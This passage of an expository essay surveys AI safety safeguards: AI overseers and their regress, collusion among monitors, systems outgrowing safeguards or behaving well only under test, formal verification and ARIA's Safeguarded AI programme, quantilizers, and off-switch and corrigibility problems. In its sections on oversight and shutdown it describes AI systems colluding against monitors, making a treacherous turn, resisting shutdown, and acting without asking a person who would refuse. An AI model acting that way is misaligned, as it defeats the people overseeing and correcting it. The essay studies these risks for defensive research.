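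Millidge's point about limited information weakens the search argument. A system can check thousands of plans without acting on them, but only against the safeguards it knows about. If it has to find the rest by trial and error, its developers may shut it down long before the 3,000th attempt. But models are learning more about their safeguards, and the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model suggests that newer ones may also search harder.

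### Safeguards made of AI

Many proposed safeguards are themselves AI systems. One model might monitor another, two might debate in front of a person, or a partly aligned model might help build its successor. In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares such plans to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla, a joke he took from the computer scientist James Mickens. He insists that no such scheme, however clever, will make Tokyo safe.

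The underlying argument is a regress. People use an AI overseer because they cannot spot the problems themselves. The overseer protects them only if it does its job faithfully, so they need to know that it is aligned, at least for that job. If they cannot check this themselves, they need another overseer, and the same question arises about that one. Adding more AI overseers cannot settle the question. People need a method they can trust without AI help, and the safety of the whole stack depends on that method.

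Wentworth worries mainly about mistakes nobody foresees. People who rely on an AI to notice problems may not notice when the AI itself goes wrong, and then they cannot recover. He also thinks that anyone with a better way to detect misalignment in a new model would already have used it on the model that helped build the new one.

Many readers replied that computing depends on what Mickens was mocking. Engineers have built very reliable machines out of unreliable parts. Memory chips correct their own errors, and storage systems keep three copies of a file in case one goes bad. If each copy is independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

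Wentworth answered that those methods rest on information theory, the mathematics of sending and storing messages. A common error-correcting code can repair any single wrong bit in a block and detect any two. He would be far more hopeful about AI oversight if alignment had anything comparable. In the terms used here, such a code is redundancy with a structural guarantee. The guarantee holds only if few bits go wrong at once, and bit errors are not deliberately arranged to violate that condition. The checking procedure is also much simpler than the data it protects, so engineers can verify it separately, but an AI overseer may be as hard to understand as the system it oversees.

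Another reply is that the regress can end with a weak system that people understand. They could use it to help train a slightly stronger one, and continue from there, stopping if any generation reports that it cannot make the next one safe. *Utilizing AI for Alignment*, an account of a conversation with Wentworth, observes that alignment researchers already get help from AI whenever they search the web. But a researcher can read and judge search results, which people cannot do with the output of a system far more capable than they are.

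Wentworth thinks a long chain of overseers makes matters worse. If each of 100 links independently has a 99% chance of holding, the whole chain has only about a 37% chance. Such a chain is the opposite of redundancy, because every link has to work. One commenter suggested running many interlinked chains, so that one broken link would not be fatal. This adds redundancy only if the chains break for different reasons.

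Another problem is that an overseer capable enough to restrain a dangerous system may be dangerous itself, unlike an ordinary barrier such as a lock. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of going wrong and an overseer misses one failure in ten. The overseer cuts the risk to 0.5%, but if it causes a new disaster of its own more than about 4.5% of the time, the developer would be better off without it. Another commenter thought this was the wrong comparison, because a company that is going to run two powerful systems anyway can choose between two copies of the same system and two different systems that check each other, and choosing different systems adds no capability.

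The blog post *"Redundant" AI alignment* models a developer that runs *n* AI systems, each looking after a different person, so that if one goes out of control the others can shut it down. Each system's capability *x* is drawn independently from the same distribution, and a system of capability *x* tries to go out of control with probability *p*(*x*). The others can stop it if their joint capacity, *C*, exceeds *x*.

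Suppose first that the systems cannot combine their strength, so that *C* is simply the capability of the strongest of the others. Only the most capable system of all can then escape. The chance of catastrophe is

E[*p*(*X*max)],

which is the average probability that the most capable of the *n* systems goes wrong. If *p* is always 5%, the risk is 5% with one system and still 5% with two hundred. Yet the systems go wrong independently, so someone who applied the formula *pⁿ* to ten of them would expect a risk of about one in ten trillion. That formula requires each safeguard to be enough alone, and here none of the weaker systems can stop the strongest.

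Adding systems can increase the risk. If capability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a system's chance of going wrong is a tenth of its capability, then one system has an average risk of 5%. The strongest of ten systems has an average capability of 10/11, so its average risk is about 9%. The risk rises because a larger group is more likely to include a very capable system, and in this example the most capable systems are the most dangerous. If more capable systems were less likely to go wrong, adding systems would help.

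The result changes completely if the other systems can pool their strength perfectly, so that *C* is the sum of their capabilities. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *p* is constant, the risk with *n* systems is *p*/(*n* − 1)! for *n* ≥ 2. When *p* is 5%, the risk is 5% for two systems, about 0.2% for five and roughly one in seven million for ten.

Real systems would presumably fall between these extremes, so the model divides the combined strength of *M* cooperating systems by *Mᶜ*, where *c* measures how much strength they lose by working together. At *c* = ½, four equally capable systems are as strong as two. At *c* = 1 or above, they gain nothing by cooperating. Another factor allows for escape being easier than capture, for instance because a system can hide its intentions until it is ready.

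In an early period, when the systems are fairly similar, guessed values for all these quantities, including an average *p* of 5%, give a risk of 15% or less with 95% confidence for ten systems, and about 1% or less for two hundred. If improvements compound, capabilities spread further apart, and the strongest system may be more capable than all the others combined. In a later scenario like this, risks above 10% remain quite likely even with two hundred systems.

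The exact figures mean little, since they depend on guesses that the post invites readers to change. The model also assumes that developers already know how to align a system with a given person, so its 5% is the risk that remains after that. And it assumes that the other systems will always help to catch the rogue one, but if several of them have gone wrong, they might help it instead.

Drexler thinks designers can make such collusion hard. It is easiest among a few systems that have similar histories and aims, communicate freely and interact repeatedly. It gets harder with many different systems that have opposing roles, limited communication and little knowledge of their wider situation. It is hardest when it can succeed only if every system joins. Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way, because varied proposals and independent critics also produce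 better answers.

Suppose each critic reviewing a harmful plan would go along with it 90% of the time. If their choices are independent and one honest critic is enough to expose the plan, twenty critics all stay silent about 12% of the time, and fifty about 0.5% of the time. Even untrustworthy critics can therefore be useful together, but only if their choices are in fact independent and people can recognise an honest warning.

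Thane Ruthenis (2023) gives a reason to doubt their independence in *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying*. People who reason badly do so in their own ways, but good reasoners tend to reach the same conclusions from the same facts. Superintelligent systems might therefore reason alike and predict each other well enough to cooperate without communicating. Ruthenis finds this plausible, though he doesn't think the case for an alliance needs it. But systems that reason alike may have different goals, and each must still benefit from cooperating. Drexler has shown that collusion is not inevitable, which answers the claim that AI oversight can never work, but he hasn't shown that the systems companies build will be different enough, which depends partly on how often their errors coincide.

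The regress argument therefore leaves some room for AI safeguards to increase safety that comes from elsewhere, such as people's understanding of the overseer or a design in which AIs gain nothing by colluding. Wentworth agrees that a plan that had already solved the hard parts of alignment could probably include AI overseers and still work, but he thinks they would add little.

### When a system outgrows its safeguards

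Developers measure how often a layer fails by testing it against the systems they have. A more capable system may find options that earlier systems could not, or behave well only because it recognises a test. So the measured failure rate may not hold for the next system, however many layers they tested.

Arbital's *Context disaster* compares testing a weak AI and then deploying a stronger one to drawing from one barrel to predict what is in another. Someone who draws items at random from a barrel can estimate what later draws from it will be like, but the sample guarantees nothing about a second barrel whose contents may differ.

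The entry is about a system's behaviour rather than its safeguards, and it describes how behaviour can get worse while the system's goal stays the same. Let *V* measure what people really value, with zero meaning that nobody ran the AI at all. The AI maximises something else, *U*. While it is weak, it picks the policy π₁ that scores best on *U* from a small set. Later it picks π₂ from a much larger set. The danger is that

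E[*V* | π₁] > 0 but E[*V* | π₂] < 0.

For example, an AI that maximises smiles may at first have no way to produce them except by doing useful work. Once it can drug people or pull their faces into smiles, the same goal leads to a terrible result. This AI was not hiding anything when it behaved well early on. In what Yudkowsky calls a "treacherous turn", the AI already knows that people would object to its plans and behaves well until they can no longer stop it.

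The same problem is worse for layers because their failure rates multiply. Five independent layers that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in 100,000 attempts. If a stronger system raises each failure rate to 50%, they all fail together about 3% of the time. Each layer has become five times more likely to fail, and the whole stack about 3,000 times more likely. A developer who relies on many mediocre layers therefore depends heavily on their failure rates not rising. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitoring had become less dependable with its new model GPT-6 Astra, which is evidence that these rates may rise.

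Developers can measure again whenever they build a stronger system, increase capability in small steps, and improve their safeguards along the way, perhaps with help from the new systems. Arbital accepts that one barrel may tell us something about another if the two are similar, and smaller steps should keep them similar. It also asks for specific reasons to expect a difference, rather than a general doubt about whether the future will resemble the past. But repeated testing works only if failures show up in the tests and people survive the ones that don't. It would miss a treacherous turn, because the results would look good until the turn happened.

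Structural guarantees have a version of the same problem, since greater capability can make their assumptions false. For instance, the guarantee that a program never writes outside its own folder depends partly on administrators not changing the permissions, which becomes less certain as AI systems get more persuasive. The guarantee still has the advantage of listing its assumptions, so a developer knows what to recheck before running a stronger system.

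## Guarantees by proof against a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI, the programme that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, is the most detailed plan for AI systems whose guarantees come with listed assumptions. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *specification* defines precisely which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification under the world model, and produces a proof or a bound that others can inspect.

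Verification doesn't require understanding how the AI works inside. A neural network that nobody understands can propose a plan, and if the plan passes the check, the guarantee holds. Used this way, a verifier only blocks plans that fail the check, so a system whose plans pass may still have bad aims.

### A tank that must not overflow

A small invented example shows how the parts fit together. A computer controls the water in a tank, which must never rise above 100 centimetres. Once a minute the computer reads the level and decides whether the inlet valve should be open, but the valve takes a minute to respond. Let *h*ₜ be the level at the start of minute *t*, and let *v*ₜ be 1 if the valve is open during that minute and 0 if it is shut. An open valve adds 4 cm a minute, and customers normally draw off 1 cm. The world model is

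*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + 4*v*ₜ − 1 + *w*ₜ, where −1 ≤ *w*ₜ ≤ 1.

The term *w*ₜ is the error margin. It covers customers drawing off anything from 0 to 2 cm a minute, with no probabilities assigned to the amounts. The specification requires *h*ₜ ≤ 100 in every minute.

The obvious proof would show that if the level is at most 100 now, it will be at most 100 a minute later. But that is false. If the level is exactly 100 and the valve is open, the tank meets the specification now and could reach 104 a minute later. The proof needs a stronger statement, called an invariant, which is true at the start and which every step preserves. Here the invariant is

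*h*ₜ + 4*v*ₜ ≤ 100,

which also counts the water that an open valve is about to add. Write *p*ₜ for the left-hand side. The controller orders the valve open for the next minute only if *p*ₜ ≤ 96. Let *c*ₜ be 1 when it gives that order and 0 otherwise, so that *v*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ. Then

*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ − 1 + *w*ₜ + 4*c*ₜ ≤ *p*ₜ + 4*c*ₜ,

because *w*ₜ is at most 1. If the controller orders the valve shut, *p* cannot rise, so it stays at or below 100. If the controller orders the valve open, *p* was at most 96 and rises by at most 4. So if the invariant holds at the start, it always holds, and the level never passes 100. These few lines cover every possible pattern of demand, which no amount of testing could do.

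Suppose the margin is wrong. The model assumes that a shut valve lets no water in, and *w*ₜ = 1 when customers draw nothing. If an old valve leaks half a centimetre a minute, *w*ₜ is 1.5 on a night with no demand. This adds 0.5 to the right side of the inequality, and the proof fails at that line. With the valve shut, a tank at 97 cm reaches the limit after six minutes and keeps filling. The error in the model is small, but over eight hours the leak adds 240 cm of water.

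A more cautious controller would not help, since the valve is already shut. Caution would help if the hidden assumption were instead that the level sensor is exact. If the sensor may read up to 2 cm low, lowering the threshold from 96 to 94 restores the proof.

### The general definition

Dalrymple and colleagues define the same pieces for any system that acts on what it observes:

- A policy, *π*, takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action.
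- A world model, *m*, takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes.
- A specification, *ψ*, gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1.
- A verifier, *V*, takes the same pair and returns a set of values meant to contain the true score, *ψ*(*π*, *m*).

A guaranteed safe system consists of all four, ⟨*π*, *m*, *ψ*, *V*⟩, with *V*(*π*, *m*) within a range people have agreed to permit. For the tank, *ψ* could be 1 if the level can never pass 100 and 0 otherwise, and the proof allows the verifier to return exactly 1.

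The world model returns a set of distributions because there are two kinds of uncertainty. If engineers know that demand is zero on one night in ten, they can put that probability into the model. If they have no idea how likely it is, the set includes a distribution for every possible probability, and the verifier has to check them all. Economists call the second kind Knightian uncertainty.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having the model list what people might do and the verifier check the specification against everything on the list. This would not require an accurate model of a human mind, but a system that must stay safe whatever people do may not be allowed to do very much.

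### Why the framework accepts probabilities

No world model is certain, so a proof of zero risk under the model is not a proof of zero risk in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, then a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

Suppose the tank's model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any given minute. The proof then supports at least 99.86% confidence for a day, but only about 59% for a year. To reach 99% for a year, the engineers would have to show that the chance is below about two in 100 million per minute. They would need evidence about valves to show this, because the proof cannot establish it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one remedy, letting a system run for a limited time and verifying it again before extending its permission.

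Some properties are also too hard to prove outright, even when the model is good. The framework therefore grades each component by how much safety it would provide if developers could make it work:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit. 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made. 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
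| Specification | 0: none. 1: human judges' intuitions. 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties. 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts. 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written rules for broad properties. 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee. 1–5: increasingly thorough tests | 6–7: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever. 8: a search that also shows how much it has left to cover | 9: a sound bound on the chance of failure, which may be zero. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

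The tank's specification is level 3 because it covers one limited property, and its verifier is level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The difference between levels 7 and 8 matters because a search that would eventually find every failure gives little assurance if nobody knows how long it will take.

### The claim that only proof will do

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made the stronger claim that developers should deploy advanced AI only as proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Hardware would run nothing else. An AI could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof.

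This arrangement works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, can be written in 300 lines of Python. An AI cannot prove something false, however clever it is, so people who trust the checker do not have to trust the AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists using AI to design a virus. In their layered defence, the machines that make DNA, the drones that might spread the virus and the chips running the AI would each operate only after receiving a proof of safety.

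Tegmark and Omohundro consider large neural networks too messy to verify directly. They propose that networks discover useful methods and other AI systems translate these into ordinary code. They argue that little would be lost, since a network's advantage lies in learning a method rather than running it. As a simple first test, they suggest training a network to sort lists and checking whether an automated tool can recover the sorting algorithm. Doing this for large models would require far more complete explanations than interpretability researchers have managed so far.

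Their argument that only proof will suffice starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, any statement that is true in every situation satisfying some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, they reason, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

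This is right for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, because someone could in principle check every state, and the finished list would be a proof. But a machine with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states, so a proof may exist but be far too long to write down. Failure to find a proof therefore does not show that a violation exists.

Tegmark and Omohundro also use "only" in two different claims. The first, that proof is the only path to guaranteed safety, is trivially true if nothing except a proof counts as a guarantee. The second, that their approach is probably the only way to avoid existential risk, requires the further premise that something will look for the flaw, and an AI with the right aims would not. They can reply that people misuse AI whatever its developers intended, and they point to a hacker who gave an open-source chatbot the goal of destroying humanity.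 Such misuse is a good reason to put strong locks on DNA machines and weapons, but a weaker reason to demand a proof for every advanced AI.

### What verifiers can check today

Researchers most often verify that a neural network is robust, meaning that small changes to an input, such as slightly brightening a photo, do not change the network's answer. A verifier cannot try every small change, so it calculates limits on what each part of the network could output.

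Suppose a tiny network has an input *x* between −1 and 1. Two units output max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and the network adds them. Each unit outputs at most 1, so a quick calculation gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum. The true maximum is 1, because whenever one unit is positive the other is zero. The verifier can find this by treating *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0 as separate cases, but each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be about 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical tools therefore split cases only when quick bounds aren't enough.

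*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved properties of 300-unit networks that were prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The proofs covered properties such as which advice a network would give when another aircraft was far away and slow. According to its developers, a later tool, α,β-CROWN, can handle image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. Leading language models are far larger. Robustness is also not what people most need to know about a language model, since an answer can stay the same under every small rewording and still be dishonest.

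Agents that learn as they act are even harder to prove guarantees for. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes methods that build verification into training. Some need an accurate model of everything that matters for safety, some require the full dynamics to be known, and others do not scale to large domains. These methods are therefore hardest to apply in open-ended settings, where a guarantee would be most valuable.

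Ordinary software is easier to verify. Programmers have verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, though Tegmark and Omohundro say it took a "gargantuan effort". They expect AI to reduce that effort, because finding a proof is a search and AI is good at searching. Breaking a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. A 40-symbol proof with two options for each symbol has about a trillion candidates, but two separate 20-symbol proofs have only about two million between them. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and one from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. Those theorems already had human proofs, so the scores are weaker evidence about how AI would do on new and complicated software.

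Another option is to verify the steps around a language model rather than the model itself. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), an agent can only propose actions, and a small program allows those that meet conditions written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. In a file system test, the program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions Koomullil had planted, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns, but missed Koomullil's target of 95%. It blocked no legitimate deletions. The evidence is limited to tests in a small sandbox by Koomullil, who works for a company. The proofs were sound, but a third of the unsafe actions still got through because the conditions did not cover them.

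### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has supported this kind of work since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to build mathematical tools, pay a team to develop AI that could use them, and show that the result worked in safety-critical industries. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verifier, which it called a gatekeeper.

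In November 2025, ARIA abandoned its search for an AI team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the needed skills anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

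The programme's current director, Nora Ammann, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved from training AI to building tools, which ARIA will release as open source. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems use. As evidence that this is possible, ARIA cites HACMS, a US military research programme that produced secure verified software a decade ago. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also describes a project studying how to use AI safely in the supply of medicines. The tools work is fully funded, but some money for applications is still unallocated. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

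Ammann expects that a direct proof may be out of reach when a neural network controls a physical system. The programme is therefore investigating neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence implies the desired property, and which is much easier to check than to find. In the tank example, the certificate is the quantity *h*ₜ + 4*v*ₜ. Someone had to think of it, but checking it took a few lines. For a power grid, an AI could train a network to serve as the certificate, and a small trusted program would check it.

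ARIA's change of course supports half of the original case for guaranteed safe AI, because it suggests that AI may make proofs easy to produce sooner than the programme's designers expected. But companies will not necessarily use a verifier on their AI just because one exists, and ARIA no longer counts on them agreeing to do so in time.

### Properties that resist a formal statement

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, distinguishes verification, which means checking whether engineers built the system right, from validation, which means checking whether they built the right system. A proof provides only verification. If the specification leaves something out, as Koomullil's conditions did, the system can satisfy it and still do damage.

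Harm is an obvious thing to forbid, and Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of it. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the default. Suppose an AI doctor gives a patient a mediocre treatment when a better one is available. The doctor has done harm if the default is the standard treatment, but not if the default is no treatment. Logic does not determine which default is right, and a system that handles many kinds of task would need a sensible one for each.

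Developers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints. But a system that optimises hard for a stand-in tends to find cases where it no longer matches the actual harm. Yudkowsky described this problem with his happiness-seeking AI. Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce the pressure to optimise by requiring specifications that a system can fully satisfy. The tank's controller meets its specification as fully with the level at 99 as at 50, so lowering the level further brings no benefit.

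They also point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes an image show a pedestrian. Some useful properties are also simple, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right password, or a DNA synthesizer that cannot make any of the pathogens on a list. These are good candidates for proof. But a list of known pathogens does not include one that an AI has just invented, so this property protects against less than people wanted.

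Their last reply is that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal target, even if only as a score for training. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on training alone, but it is less convincing against layered protection, because a person reviewing an agent's plan can reject it without being able to define what is wrong with it. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools to help people find mistakes in them.

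### When the model is wrong

Verified software offers some of the best evidence of what proofs can achieve. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions, and its developers proved that its core translates correctly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ordinary compilers on randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers. In CompCert they found errors in parts the proof did not cover, but none of the optimisation errors they found in the others. After about six years of processor time, CompCert's latest version at the time was the only compiler they could not catch producing wrong code.

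One of CompCert's faults was a mistake in its world model. The description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the compiler could produce instructions with numbers that did not fit on the real one.

Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in three verified distributed systems, which coordinate many computers. Their *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most occurred where verified code interacted with the operating system or the network, and a few were in specifications or the verification tools. In both studies, proof removed the kinds of error it addressed, and the remaining errors were in people's assumptions.

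Engineers design and document processors, but critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can model what matters most, such as human bodies and societies. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA machine that verifies that the risk of a sequence being used harmfully is below a set limit. To do this for an unfamiliar virus, the verifier would need to predict its effects on people. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* said such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated about 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated ones.

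Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could cause a catastrophe only by reliably carrying out complicated plans, which would require accurate predictions. If the world is predictable enough for AI to be that dangerous, they argue, people should be able to build good enough models of it. But the verifier's task is harder than the attacker's. An attacker needs to predict only that one plan will work, and can choose a plan whose effects are easy to foresee. A verifier that approves new DNA sequences must be right about every one it approves. It can avoid the difficult predictions by rejecting anything unfamiliar, but this blocks much useful research.

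They also argue that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. Engineers can then test those beliefs, as they could test the tank's valve for leaks, but not assumptions that nobody thought to state. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot has learned its world model mostly from the main corridor. The model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen a forklift there.

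A proof also has to apply to the machine in use. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that detects tampering and erases its own secret keys, with proofs that cover every physically possible attack, but they list this as an open problem. The user of a chatbot in a distant data centre would also need some reason to believe that the proof describes the program sending the answers.

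Since some assumptions will fail, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the world model against observations while the system runs, and switching to a trustworthy backup if they don't match. According to the model of the tank, the level cannot rise once the valve is shut. If it rises even a few millimetres, the model is wrong, and an emergency drain could open before the water reaches the top. This works because the leak is slow and shows up in the sensor readings. But if a verifier wrongly approves a dangerous DNA sequence, there may be no sign of the error until people fall ill.

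## Guarantees from the design of the agent

A verifier's guarantees are only as reliable as its model of the world, and nobody has an adequate model of a human body or a society. Some researchers therefore look for guarantees in the agent itself. They restrict how it chooses actions, rank obedience above its task, or try to build a system with no goals. These proposals resemble Teller's reactor, whose fuel damped the reaction whatever the operators did. The proposals still depend on assumptions, but these are mostly about the agent rather than its surroundings.

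### Sampling from what people already do

Suppose a company tells an AI to make money on the stock market. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that an AI that simply maximises profit ignores whether it causes a crash. The post announced an alternative by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, which she called a quantilizer.

A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal and keeps the best fraction *q*. It then picks one of those at random, weighted by how often the traders would choose it, instead of searching for the best possible action. With *q* = 1 it imitates the traders, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

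Let *D* be the trusted distribution, *Q* the quantilizer's, and *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 the harm that action *a* does. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely under *Q* as under *D*, so

E_Q[*c*] ≤ E_D[*c*] / *q*.

If a human's trade has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash and *q* is 0.01, a quantilizer's trade has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. This bound holds even if nobody knows which trades are dangerous and the goal ranks all of them at the top.

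*When to use quantilization* explains that if the developer insists that no action become more than *t* times as likely as before, quantilizing with *q* = 1/*t* scores higher on the goal than any other rule. But the bound limits only harm, so if traders also do some good that the goal ignores, such as keeping markets liquid, a quantilizer may stop doing it.

The bound weakens quickly when the agent acts many times. If each of 10,000 trades independently carries the full one-in-10,000 risk, the chance of at least one crash is about 63%. Harm that takes several steps is worse. Suppose three ordinary trades would together cause a crash, and a human trader makes each of them 1% of the time, independently. The trader makes all three one time in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could make each of them every time, if each happens to rank in the top 1%. In general, quantilizing *k* steps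 separately multiplies the bound by 1/*q* each time:

E_Q[*c*] ≤ E_D[*c*] / *qᵏ*.

Here that is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1, which guarantees nothing.

The agent could instead quantilize over whole plans, so the factor of 100 would apply only once. But people seldom have a trusted distribution of long plans, and the top 1% of human plans may not be good enough for the tasks they want a powerful AI to do.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent samples from the trusted distribution, but in practice a neural network would have to imitate the traders. If the network gave the dangerous trade a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the bound would rise from one in 10,000 to one in ten.

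Developers already do something similar when they draw *n* answers from a language model and keep the one that scores highest. No answer can become more than *n* times as likely this way, so the same kind of bound holds. The bound is informative only if developers know how often the original model does serious harm.

### The trouble with an off-switch

A quantilizer limits what an agent does by mistake, but people may also want to stop it. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem of corrigibility in 2015. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases their requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

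- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or cause anyone to press it.
- Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The second and third requirements are hard to satisfy together. Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 points by carrying on. If its designers make shutdown worth 9 points, it has a reason to stop the button from being pressed. If they make shutdown worth 11, it has a reason to press the button itself. It has neither reason only when shutdown is worth exactly 10, and any change in the points it expects from carrying on gives it one of them again. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this a knife edge.

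Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, suggested a bonus that adjusts itself so that shutting down and carrying on are always worth the same to the agent. Thornley objects that such an agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody will ever shut it down, so it has no reason to keep the button working. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proposes a safety layer for arbitrarily advanced agents and reports that agents with this layer do have an incentive to protect its key parts. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes" and tested it in simulations. In a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break the layer, which matters because an AI's surroundings include people who want to misuse it.

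### Obedience from uncertainty

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that an agent might leave its off-switch alone because it is unsure what people want. In their off-switch game, a robot considers an action whose value to a person is *U*. The person knows *U* and the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the person decide. The person will allow the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], and

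E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The right-hand side is the highest expected value the robot can get without asking the person. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting without asking has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2. Asking first has an expected value of 8, because the person blocks the action when it is worth −30.

The result assumes that the robot shares the person's goals and that the person judges correctly. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting in this example is worth 8 − 14*e*, which is better than acting if *e* is below about 43%. The guarantee weakens as the robot learns and becomes more certain. Once it is 99% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 3% of the time.

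Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, objected that the robot may also be sure for bad reasons. It interprets people's behaviour using assumptions its programmers wrote. If those assumptions wrongly rule out the bad case, the robot will treat an order to stop as the person's mistake, and Carey described cases in which such errors remove its incentive to obey. This is a serious flaw in a safety measure, because people are most likely to try to switch the robot off when it has misunderstood them.

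A robot can disobey a person even when it has made no mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a person and an AI who share the same goal but see different things. Suppose a robot wants to delete some files. Only the robot knows whether a backup exists, and only the person knows whether anyone needs the files. Each has an independent 50% chance of being true. Deleting is worth 2, unless someone needs the files and there is no backup, in which case it is worth −5. If the robot always asks, a person who knows that the files are needed will refuse, because the average of 2 and −5 is negative. The average result is 1. If the robot deletes without asking when there is a backup, and asks otherwise, the average result is 1.5. Under the best joint strategy, the robot therefore sometimes acts without asking a person who would have refused, and if it is wrong about the backup,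 nobody can stop it. Giving the person more information can even make the robot less willing to wait.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic about what a request to stop can achieve. Thorstad's dog would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that gives any weight to human preferences should take it seriously. Thorstad concludes that theorems about agents resisting shutdown do not show that agents would resist on the brink of catastrophe, unless we also assume that the agents badly misunderstand what people want or are largely indifferent to it.

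This is a good reply to anyone who thinks resistance is inevitable. It does not provide a guarantee, because developers cannot confirm whether the agent cares about human preferences.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi's design does not rely on the agent being uncertain. It gives an assistant five separate scores, ranked in this order:

1. deference, which is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down
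2. keeping the off-switch working
3. telling the truth
4. caution, which penalises actions that change how well the assistant could pursue a range of other goals
5. the ordinary task, with a score between −*B* and *B*

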